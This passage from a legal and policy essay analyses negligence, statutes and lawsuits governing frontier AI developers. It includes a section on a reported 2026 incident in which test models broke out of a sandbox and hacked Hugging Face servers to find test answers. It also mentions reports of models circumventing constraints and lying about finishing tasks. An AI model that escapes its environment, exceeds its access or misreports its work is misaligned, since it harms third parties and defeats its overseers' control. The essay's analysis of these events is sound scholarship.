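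These scores rate documents, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests, and the criteria favour practices that suit older industries. Regardless of how the companies rank, one that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Judging a developer by the standards of its own industry would therefore mean using a standard well below what other dangerous industries expect.

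### The argument from competitors

All three developers let their competitors' behaviour affect how much risk they accept. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis, arguing that the risk from its own models is relatively lower once one considers the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If three companies already offer a model that can help an attacker, a fourth such model may hardly change the attacker's chances. A careful company that withdraws also gives up its customers, its influence over regulation and any safety research that requires powerful models. The same dangerous ability may then remain available, with fewer people working to control it.

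This argument fits the marginal Hand formula well, because a precaution prevents little expected loss if attackers can use another company's model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that five developers offer similar models, a serious attack would do $100 billion of damage, and a safeguard costs each developer $50 million a year.

| Developers with the safeguard | Yearly chance of an attack | Expected loss |
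|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $1 billion |
| One | 0.98% | $980 million |
| Four | 0.9% | $900 million |
| All five | 0.1% | $100 million |

The first developer to act would spend $50 million to save $20 million, so it could use the formula to justify doing nothing. Every other developer could do the same. Yet if all five acted, they would together spend $250 million and save $900 million. Once four have acted, the fifth developer's safeguard would save $800 million, so it could no longer use the formula to justify leaving the safeguard out.

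When companies point to their competitors, lawyers usually reply that custom is not a complete defence, as in *The T.J. Hooper*. HSE takes a similar view of universal practice. This answers a developer who says only that nobody else uses the safeguard either, but it does not fully answer the stronger argument that the safeguard would have made no difference. That argument concerns causation and the size of the risk reduction, and courts take both seriously.

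A developer could argue that its carelessness did not cause the damage because the attack would have happened anyway. American law makes an exception when, for example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Someone who carelessly started one of the fires cannot escape liability by blaming the other. The exception may not apply here, because a competing model that the attacker never used is not much like a second fire. Even so, a court seems unlikely to excuse a shop that sold a rifle to a drunk customer, even if the shop proved that the one next door would have done the same. The developer would at least need good evidence that the attacker would have turned to another model and succeeded with it.

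When a court decides what a reasonable developer would have done, it also sets an example for all five developers, which no single developer can do. If the court considers the safeguard's value when everyone adopts it, the relevant comparison is $250 million against $900 million. The argument is weaker still under section 3 of the British Act, if that section applies, because the duty concerns the risks from the employer's own undertaking and the employer bears the burden of proof.

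The factual assumptions behind the argument are also open to question. The argument applies best to misuse, where one model can substitute for another. If a model sabotages its own developer's safety research, similar models elsewhere do not make that less harmful. The first developer to reach a new ability cannot point to a competitor that already offers it. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of its competitor scenarios applies.

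The word "unavoidably" raises a deeper problem, because a leading company influences what its competitors do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He also argues that good safety practices spread, because other companies become much more interested in a practice when recruits tell them they chose Anthropic for it. If he is right on both points, releasing a model adds more risk than the model itself poses, and adopting a safeguard also reduces risk at other companies. A marginal analysis that treats competitors' behaviour as fixed leaves out both effects.

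The argument is therefore a better reason to bind every developer to the same rule than to excuse any one of them. Anthropic partly accepts this. It wants independent bodies to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers, and it restricts its own use of marginal analysis. If industry-wide risk is high and the company partly justifies going ahead by pointing to its competitors, it must publish its comparison with them and describe what it has done to promote regulation. If the argument is a major part of its justification, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the Risk Report.

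### Limits that developers could share

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a way for developers to restrain themselves together. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to each next word or piece of a word, and its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to what actually came next. Then

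perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Models with lower perplexity tend to be more capable.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, endorsed agreed limits on 30 November. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to have safeguards in place before each step up in intelligence.

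Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's loss figures, which developers rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But he thinks that, as the basis for a limit, it has drawbacks that a complete system for pacing AI development would need to mitigate. In the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, the model learns skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A developer could make a model more capable in that stage without affecting its pretraining loss.

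A limit on loss alone would miss such improvements, though Pachocki had proposed using it with other measurements. In Koessler and colleagues' terms, pretraining loss lies somewhere between compute and capability. It is a better guide to a model's abilities than the amount of computation, but it does not show whether the model can help someone build a weapon. Developers could use it to decide when to stop and look more closely, as Koessler and colleagues propose for compute thresholds.

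A shared limit would weaken the argument from competitors, since a developer that paused at the limit could expect the others to pause too. But developers who adopt the limit voluntarily can also abandon it, as Anthropic did with its promise about acceptable levels. Keeping to the limit would not be a complete defence in negligence, because an agreed industry standard is still a custom. The developers would also have to agree on which monitoring milestone justifies going past the limit, and a limit on perplexity does not settle how large a remaining chance of catastrophe is acceptable when they do.

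## Legislatures choose legal standards for frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have made reasonable care a statutory duty for frontier developers. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or criminal conduct by a largely unsupervised model. The definition also included other harms of similar gravity.

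Before training a model, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol describing how it would take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, the developer would have had to test the model and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. It would also have had to take reasonable care to make the model's actions traceable, which would have helped injured people prove causation.

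A separate clause banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, however careful its developer had been. A company could adopt every known safeguard and still estimate a 1% chance that its model would lead to a mass-casualty attack. It may well have taken reasonable care over the safeguards, but the ban could still apply. The clause would have required courts to decide whether an activity should go ahead at all, which they usually avoid in negligence cases. The bill did not specify how large a risk was unreasonable or whether a model's benefits could justify it.

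The developer would have judged its own compliance first, with an independent audit every year from 2026. The state attorney general could then have sued over violations. Fines would have been capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the first fine could not have exceeded $10 million, one-fiftieth of the damage a cyberattack had to cause to count as critical. But the attorney general could also have sought damages, and courts could have made affiliated companies pay if the developer had unreasonably structured itself to avoid liability.

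The final text of SB 1047 limited some fines to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but it put no such condition on injunctions. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide that favours the bill, describes the same limits. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that a late amendment, requested by Anthropic, stopped the attorney general from suing until critical harm was imminent or had happened, which overstates the change.

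### Could developers have known what the bill required?

Business groups complained that the duty was too vague. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if its developer could not completely rule out a third party using it to cause critical harm. It compared the bill to making engine designers guarantee that nobody would build a dangerous car around their engine.

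The answer to the Chamber's question is yes. Reasonable care does not require eliminating every possibility of harm, as the cricket club's victory in *Bolton v Stone* shows. Even an earlier draft of the bill, which required "reasonable assurance" of safety, stated that this did not mean full certainty. According to Brookings, replacing that phrase with "reasonable care" probably made the bill less rigorous but more predictable, because courts have applied the reasonable care standard for centuries.

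The AI researcher Andrew Ng made a better objection to an earlier draft of the bill in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. He imagined a developer that adopts safeguards it sincerely believes are reasonable. A few years later, after opinions about AI have changed, a prosecutor persuades a jury that the safeguards were unreasonable. Ng added that even leading researchers disagreed about what harms models might cause and how to protect against them.

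In principle, a court must judge the developer by what people could have known at the time, as Denning insisted in *Roe*. This is only partly reassuring, because Viscusi's mock jurors made especially large errors about improbable accidents with very large losses.

The bill's supporters replied that developers already owe a duty of reasonable care under tort law, and that the bill mostly clarified this duty. Their argument is a good defence of the rules on protocols and testing but a weaker defence of the ban on release. In an ordinary negligence case, somebody has already suffered damage and the court can examine how it happened. Under the ban, a court might have had to decide whether the risk of an unprecedented disaster was too high.

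The bill listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks. These would have helped a developer organise its safety work, but the list omitted the cost of safeguards and included no method for weighing that cost against the probability and severity of harm. Comparison with other developers would also have set a low standard, given how poorly Stelling and colleagues later scored the industry's frameworks.

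*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains why the reasonableness standard may be especially hard to apply to AI. It works well when people broadly agree about good practice, but programmers have argued for decades about what counts as reasonable software development. Choi suggests that customary care, the standard for doctors and lawyers, may fit AI better. Under that standard, a doctor who follows a recognised minority school of medicine is not negligent, even if most other doctors strongly disagree. Applied to AI, it would allow different approaches but still treat practices that every expert rejects as negligent.

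A customary-care standard would make the law more predictable, but courts would lose the power Hand claimed in *The T.J. Hooper* to find a whole industry careless. That power matters more for frontier AI than for medicine, because doctors can see which treatments harm their patients, while developers have no record of catastrophes that would reveal which safety practices fail.

Critics of SB 1047 were right that nobody could have known in advance exactly how much catastrophic risk was unreasonable. Nobody can know in advance exactly what Britain's "reasonably practicable" standard requires either, but codes and guidance from the Health and Safety Executive do much to make that duty usable. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider official guidance and industry best practice, but little of either existed in 2024.

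Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous, and that it applied strict rules to even the most basic functions of a large model. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and did not mention reasonable care.

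### California and New York turn to published frameworks

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

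A risk threshold needs both a severity and a likelihood, but this definition gives numbers only for severity. It also counts only single incidents, so ten separate attacks that each injured 40 people would not meet the casualty threshold. The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework explaining how they set capability thresholds and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It does not forbid the release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

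The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Legislators had reduced this maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Since each company writes its own framework, the law can penalise the company that promised more. Suppose one company promises not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and another promises only to consider appropriate safeguards. If both release such a model, only the first has clearly broken its framework. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

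In SB 53's findings, the legislature wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This sounds more like the Hand formula than gross disproportion, but the finding imposes no duty, and the attorney general cannot sue a developer for ignoring it. SB 53 leaves developers' other legal duties intact, so they still owe reasonable care under negligence law.

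New York came closer to enacting the ban that California had abandoned. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused by certain weapons or by largely unsupervised model conduct that would be a crime if a person committed it. When a human attacker intervened, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, it could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm, and the attacker's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of its activities. That last condition resembles Lord Reid's requirement in *Dorset Yacht* that the intervening act be very likely.

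The governor signed this version on 19 December 2025 after negotiating a replacement with legislators. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and leaves out the ban. It adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk and the same finding about due care.

| | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
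|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a framework and comply with it |
| Casualty figure | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions | Yes | Not among the listed remedies |

The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after it became law. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment on 27 March. The ban may therefore have been formally in force for about a week.

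The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules on reporting and publication. But neither state lets an official reject a framework because it allows too much risk.

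Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028. A draft of California's SB 53 included audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but legislators dropped them. Auditors can check whether a company keeps its promises, but they cannot judge whether those promises are good enough without a standard for the risk itself. Ramakrishnan goes further, arguing that officials or neutral experts need the power to ensure that developers properly investigate and reduce their risks.

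### Europe asks developers to justify what they accept

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health, safety and security. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply.

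Under the code's safety and security chapter, a provider must define its own criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable and explain why those criteria are appropriate. For the main dangers, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the criteria must include measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model has not reached. The provider must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may not work as well as expected. It may go ahead only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

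The code therefore lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable, as California does, but requires it to defend that decision to the European Commission's AI Office, which can question the defence. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and in serious cases to require them to restrict or withdraw a model. A provider that does not sign the code has to satisfy the Act in some other way.

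This requirement resembles HSE's approach of making those who create a risk justify it, but it lacks the figures HSE published for tolerable risk. Two providers could set very different criteria and both give plausible reasons. Whether it has any force will depend on whether the Commission is prepared to tell a provider that its criteria are too loose.

### Proposals in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court. The US attorney general and the states could also sue. A claim over a system's design would depend on whether the developer took reasonable care, and in particular on whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The bill would settle whether AI software is a product, which state courts have left unclear,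 but it would still apply mainly after someone has been injured.

In September 2026, several senators from both parties went further and called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users when advanced models are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more reason to combat cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. The effect of such liability would depend heavily on the mental state required. Criminal punishment is easy to justify for a company that knowingly supplied a hacker, but harder for one that underestimated how many hackers would get past its safeguards.

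Anthropic proposed giving the government a much narrower power to act before harm occurs. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, The Next Web reported, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, though the company said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

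"Imminent" is a poor test for improbable disasters. Suppose officials prove that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and that a $10 million safeguard would remove the danger. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so omitting the safeguard is negligent under the Hand formula. Yet a judge could reasonably decide that such an unlikely disaster is not imminent. The draft would also have put the burden of proof on the government, although the developer holds most of the evidence.

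### Does Britain's 1974 Act already apply?

Britain has no statute specific to frontier AI, but section 3 of the 1974 Act, which protects people other than a company's employees, may already cover some of the same risks. It applies to how an employer conducts its "undertaking". The word does not exclude software companies, and building and releasing models is an AI developer's main business.

The closest precedent is *R v Mara* (1987), in which a cleaning company left its machines in a supermarket and let the shop's staff use them. A damaged cable electrocuted one of the staff while the cleaners were away. The Court of Appeal held that making the machines available was part of how the company conducted its undertaking. By analogy, a developer that lets the public use a dangerous model is conducting its undertaking. The analogy is weaker once a developer has released a model's weights, because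 others can then run and alter the model without further involvement from the developer.

Criminal misuse by a customer would not necessarily be a defence. Austin Rover escaped conviction because it had no good reason to expect the contractor's employees to misuse the thinner. Frontier developers publish assessments of how criminals might misuse their models, so they would find it harder to argue that they had no good reason to expect misuse. A prosecutor would not have to wait for an attack, because section 3 requires only the possibility of danger.

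The section protects health and safety but not property, so a cyberattack that emptied bank accounts without endangering anyone would fall outside it. The Act applies mainly to activities in Great Britain, so it would be easier to apply to work at Google DeepMind's London offices than to a model that an American company built and ran in California.

HSE's published approach to AI concentrates on the workplace. HSE expects employers to assess uses of AI that affect health and safety and to reduce the risks, including those from poor cybersecurity, so far as is reasonably practicable. The approach also covers AI in the machinery and other workplace products that HSE regulates. It is not a policy on releasing general-purpose models to the public, and HSE has no obvious expertise in judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

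Section 3 can probably be read to cover a British developer whose model foreseeably endangered people, but neither companies nor inspectors can rely on this until a court confirms it. If it does apply, it is stricter than any of the American laws now in force. An inspector could serve a prohibition notice without a judge's approval, though the company could appeal to a tribunal.

The table compares the main standards, with the 1974 Act included on the assumption that it applies.

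| Text | Standard | Who judges, and when | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer and auditor first, then a court | Fines based on training cost, damages, injunctions |
| California SB 53, in force 2026 | Compliance with the developer's own published framework | Developer first, then a court if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million per violation |
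| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as California | Developer first, then a court if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Similar to California, plus audits | Independent auditor every year from 2028 | Civil penalties |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Systemic risk acceptable under criteria the provider must justify | Provider before release, then the Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, restriction or withdrawal |
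| AI LEAD Act, proposed 2025 | Reasonable care in design, among other product liability rules | A federal court, mainly after injury | Damages |
| Anthropic's draft, reported 2026 | No imminent catastrophic risk | A court, with the burden on the government | Order blocking the model |
| Britain's 1974 Act, section 3 | Risk to the public reduced so far as is reasonably practicable | Inspector before harm, or a criminal court, with the burden largely on the employer | Prohibition notice, unlimited fine, prison |

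## Negligence claims test whether AI harms were foreseeable, 2024 to 2026

The new American statutes leave developers' ordinary duty of care in place, and people who blame chatbots for deaths and injuries have been suing under it since 2024. The first major case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversation on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. She sued Character Technologies and Google for negligence, defective design and other wrongs.

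In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. Under Florida law, someone who creates a foreseeable zone of risk generally owes a duty of care to the people in it, and the judge found that Garcia had alleged enough to establish that duty. She also treated the app as a product, at least for claims about its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Judges assume the claimant's allegations are true at this stage, so she did not decide whether anyone had been careless. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four related ones, so no jury will decide that question.

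### Chatbots, suicides and shootings

In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. As Ramakrishnan recounts, they allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought forward the release of the GPT-4o model to beat Google by one day, that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time, and that the company compressed months of planned testing into a week. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model passed. It also alleges that Adam was already mentally ill, which could matter for causation.

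This defence makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen such a harm, since a company that tests for effects on mental health must think they are possible. The main dispute is whether the testing was good enough and whether better testing would have saved Adam. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

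More than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI by June 2026, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Courts had also refused to let chatbot companies use Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two over harm to users' mental health. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who blames ChatGPT's medical advice for delaying his treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

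Foreseeability is more contested when a user hurts someone else. One claimant alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

OpenAI made a similar argument on 7 December 2026 about a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which a ChatGPT user killed eight people. It told the court that it did not have the duty a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The company also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures are good evidence that the safeguards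 often worked, but also that OpenAI's systems had an unusual number of signs that something was wrong.

The argument that OpenAI had no duty to warn police is strongest if the company was only a bystander. People generally have no duty to prevent a stranger's crime, but they do have a duty not to carelessly increase the danger. Claimants who can prove that ChatGPT encouraged or helped an attacker may therefore not need to show that OpenAI should have called the police.

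On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging under consumer protection law that ChatGPT had contributed to mass shootings and suicides. Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, the state then asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. Negligence claims for damages do not ask a court to restrict development in this way.

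All of these suits concern harm to individuals, not catastrophe. Courts have long handled cases involving suicides, shootings and bad medical advice, and a jury can read the user's conversation with the chatbot. A ruling that OpenAI should have foreseen a vulnerable teenager's death would not show that it should have foreseen a pandemic.

### The breach at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 was closer to the dangers that worry AI safety researchers, although it did much less damage than they fear. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a testing environment and reached the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. Hugging Face published its own timeline of the intrusion.

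*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) summarises what journalists found next. OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week after the breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI later disclosed that its models had also breached several other services. The data known to have been taken, answers to a test of hacking ability, was fairly harmless.

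A non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of disabling safeguards against hacking and giving its agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. LASST wants an injunction against similar conduct and relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and computer access statutes, not on negligence. The rule that limits recovery for purely financial loss could hinder a negligence claim by Hugging Face, since nobody was hurt and the main cost may have been staff time.

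California law also bars defendants from arguing in their defense that an AI acted on its own, but they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

Lawyers have drawn different lessons from the breach. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected AI behaviour as a foreseeable sign of inadequate safeguards. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "rogue agents", which many of the officials investigating OpenAI have used. They argue that an investigation focused on the model's behaviour, rather than on the test's design and the managers' decisions, may give OpenAI a defence.

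The choice of words matters because foreseeability depends on how a court describes the event. A company that gives hacking tasks to a capable model with weak safeguards can easily foresee that the model might break into something, though perhaps nobody could have predicted that it would enter the affected company's servers to look for test answers.

### The dispute over foreseeability

An older worry was that no one could anticipate AI errors. The law professor Andrew Selbst observed in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that scholars of AI and tort law had mostly set negligence aside. He argued that people who rely on AI to make decisions, such as doctors and drivers, often cannot predict when the system will be wrong, so they may act reasonably and still injure someone. His argument still holds for many users, but it is weaker for developers, who choose how to train a model, test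 it before release and publish much of what they find.

Those publications are the best evidence that AI harms are foreseeable. They include OpenAI's report about novices and biological threats, and Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that state-sponsored hackers had used its model, Claude. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach, the evaluator METR published AI companies' own reports of models circumventing constraints and lying about whether they had finished a task. Under *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, only the general kind of harm must be foreseeable, so a claimant need not show that anyone predicted the exact attack.

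Evidence of risk also accumulates, as it did with the cracked ampoules in *Roe v Minister of Health*. Whatever OpenAI could have known before July 2026, any developer that runs a similar test now has a public example of what may go wrong.

Developers can reply that a general warning does not tell them what to guard against. A model for driving cars can fail in a limited number of ways, but a general-purpose model has so many uses that, as Ramakrishnan concedes, its developer has much more trouble foreseeing misuse. If courts treated every misuse as foreseeable because the developer had once listed it as possible, foreseeability would no longer limit liability. Some in the industry think only those who build specific applications should be liable. Ramakrishnan rejects this but accepts that courts may need to limit the duty in many cases of misuse.

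The unpredictability of a model's internal workings is a weaker objection. Courts can examine a developer's tests, safeguards and reasons for releasing a model without tracing the calculations behind a particular answer, just as they can decide whether an employer trained a driver properly without understanding the driver's brain.

The lack of reliable probabilities is a more serious problem because it makes it hard to say how much a reasonable developer should have done. The harm can still be foreseeable, since even a very unlikely event can be. Suppose experts put the chance that an agent escapes during a test at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, and an escape would do $50 million of damage. The expected loss is then between $500 and $500,000. Under the Hand formula, a developer must take a precaution that would prevent the escape if it costs $400 and may omit it if it costs $1 million,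 whichever expert is right. The disagreement matters only if the precaution costs between $500 and $500,000.

If the possible damage were $1 trillion, the disputed range of precaution costs would run from $10 million to $10 billion. Many of a developer's hardest decisions, including whether to delay a release, fall within that range. Courts can therefore require cheap and obvious precautions without settling the probabilities, but they have much less basis for a ruling when the precaution is expensive and the potential harm is catastrophic.

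### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence law largely because it is general. The same model can be used as a tutor, a programmer or an independent agent, and it can cause harm before anyone buys it. Product liability applies only to things that someone sells or distributes, so it would not cover a model that escapes during internal testing or one whose weights an employee steals. The duty of reasonable care covers both cases, at least if they lead to physical injury or property damage.

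Courts have already applied that duty to dangerous materials that criminals might steal. After a man died in the 2001 anthrax attacks, the Florida Supreme Court held in *United States v. Stevens* (2008) that those who keep anthrax have a duty to guard against its theft and criminal misuse. Because anthrax is so dangerous, the court found that the duty applied even to a stranger's deliberate crime. The case may therefore be the best precedent for claims over a stolen model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

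The argument about benefits to people who never pay the developer applies to everyday questions too. Suppose users ask a model how much of a common medicine is unsafe, and its answers prevent 50 accidental overdoses for every deliberate one they make possible. If the developer had to pay for every deliberate overdose, it would have a strong reason to make the model refuse, because it would earn nothing from preventing the accidents. Under negligence, it would pay only if giving the answer was unjustified.

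Supporters of strict liability, including Weil and Shavell, would deal with this by subsidising activities that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan replies that even a generously subsidised developer would save money by making its model refuse that question. Only a subsidy for particular answers would change this, and no legislature is likely to design one. The reply is convincing, but lawsuits are expensive even for a developer that wins, so under negligence it may still make its model too cautious unless judges dismiss weak claims early.

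Claimants must pay to find out what happened inside the AI company. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would let them reach a jury without evidence of carelessness beyond the malfunction itself. It extends *res ipsa loquitur*, the old doctrine that some accidents are themselves evidence of carelessness. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, for example, the jury may infer that someone in the warehouse was careless.

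Courts could treat a system's behaviour as a malfunction if it would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a human did it, if it violates clear public expectations of safety, or if it contradicts the developer's specific intentions. A chatbot that urges a teenager to kill himself would be malfunctioning under any of these definitions. If a chatbot suggested a plausible but mistaken diagnosis to a doctor, the patient would have to prove carelessness in the ordinary way, because the mistake would not meet any of them.

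The rule would help claimants most with unpredictability, because they would not have to identify the test that would have revealed the fault. Its effect on misuse claims is less clear, because a model that writes malware for a criminal has done what the user asked, though perhaps not what its developer intended.

### Strict liability for risks that nobody can insure

Weil thinks negligence claims will often fail even when a model's behaviour is plainly dangerous. A claimant must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that current law does not count a decision not to build or deploy the model as one. If dangerous behaviour emerges that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, the claimant may have no other precaution to identify. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* likewise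 asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk.

Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer would risk punitive damages if it told a jury that it had released a dangerous model because it could not make the model safer.

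The drug case is only partly comparable. A drug that nobody should take is easy to condemn, but a frontier model may be very useful to almost everyone and still carry a small chance of disaster. Courts have little experience of forbidding such a product, so Weil's objection is strongest for catastrophic risks, which matter most here.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about causation. Weil notes that a claimant who proves that a developer skipped a test must also prove that the test would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody understands the model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a prescription drug overdose case, a federal appeals court let the factfinder infer causation because the defendant's mistake had increased the chance of the kind of harm that followed.

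Weil proposes strict liability for a class of AI harms, so plaintiffs would not have to prove carelessness. Strict liability alone would not address catastrophes too large for any company or insurer to pay for, or human extinction, after which no one could sue. Weil therefore also proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents related to the larger risk, so that the developer would pay for that risk in advance, in amounts it can afford.

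Suppose that a model has a 10% chance each year of causing an accident that does $20 million of damage. It also has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million a year. If the developer pays only when the smaller accident happens, a court would have to add $1 billion to the $20 million, because a 10% chance of paying $1 billion is worth $100 million. More generally,

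punitive damages = expected yearly loss from the catastrophe / yearly chance of the smaller accident

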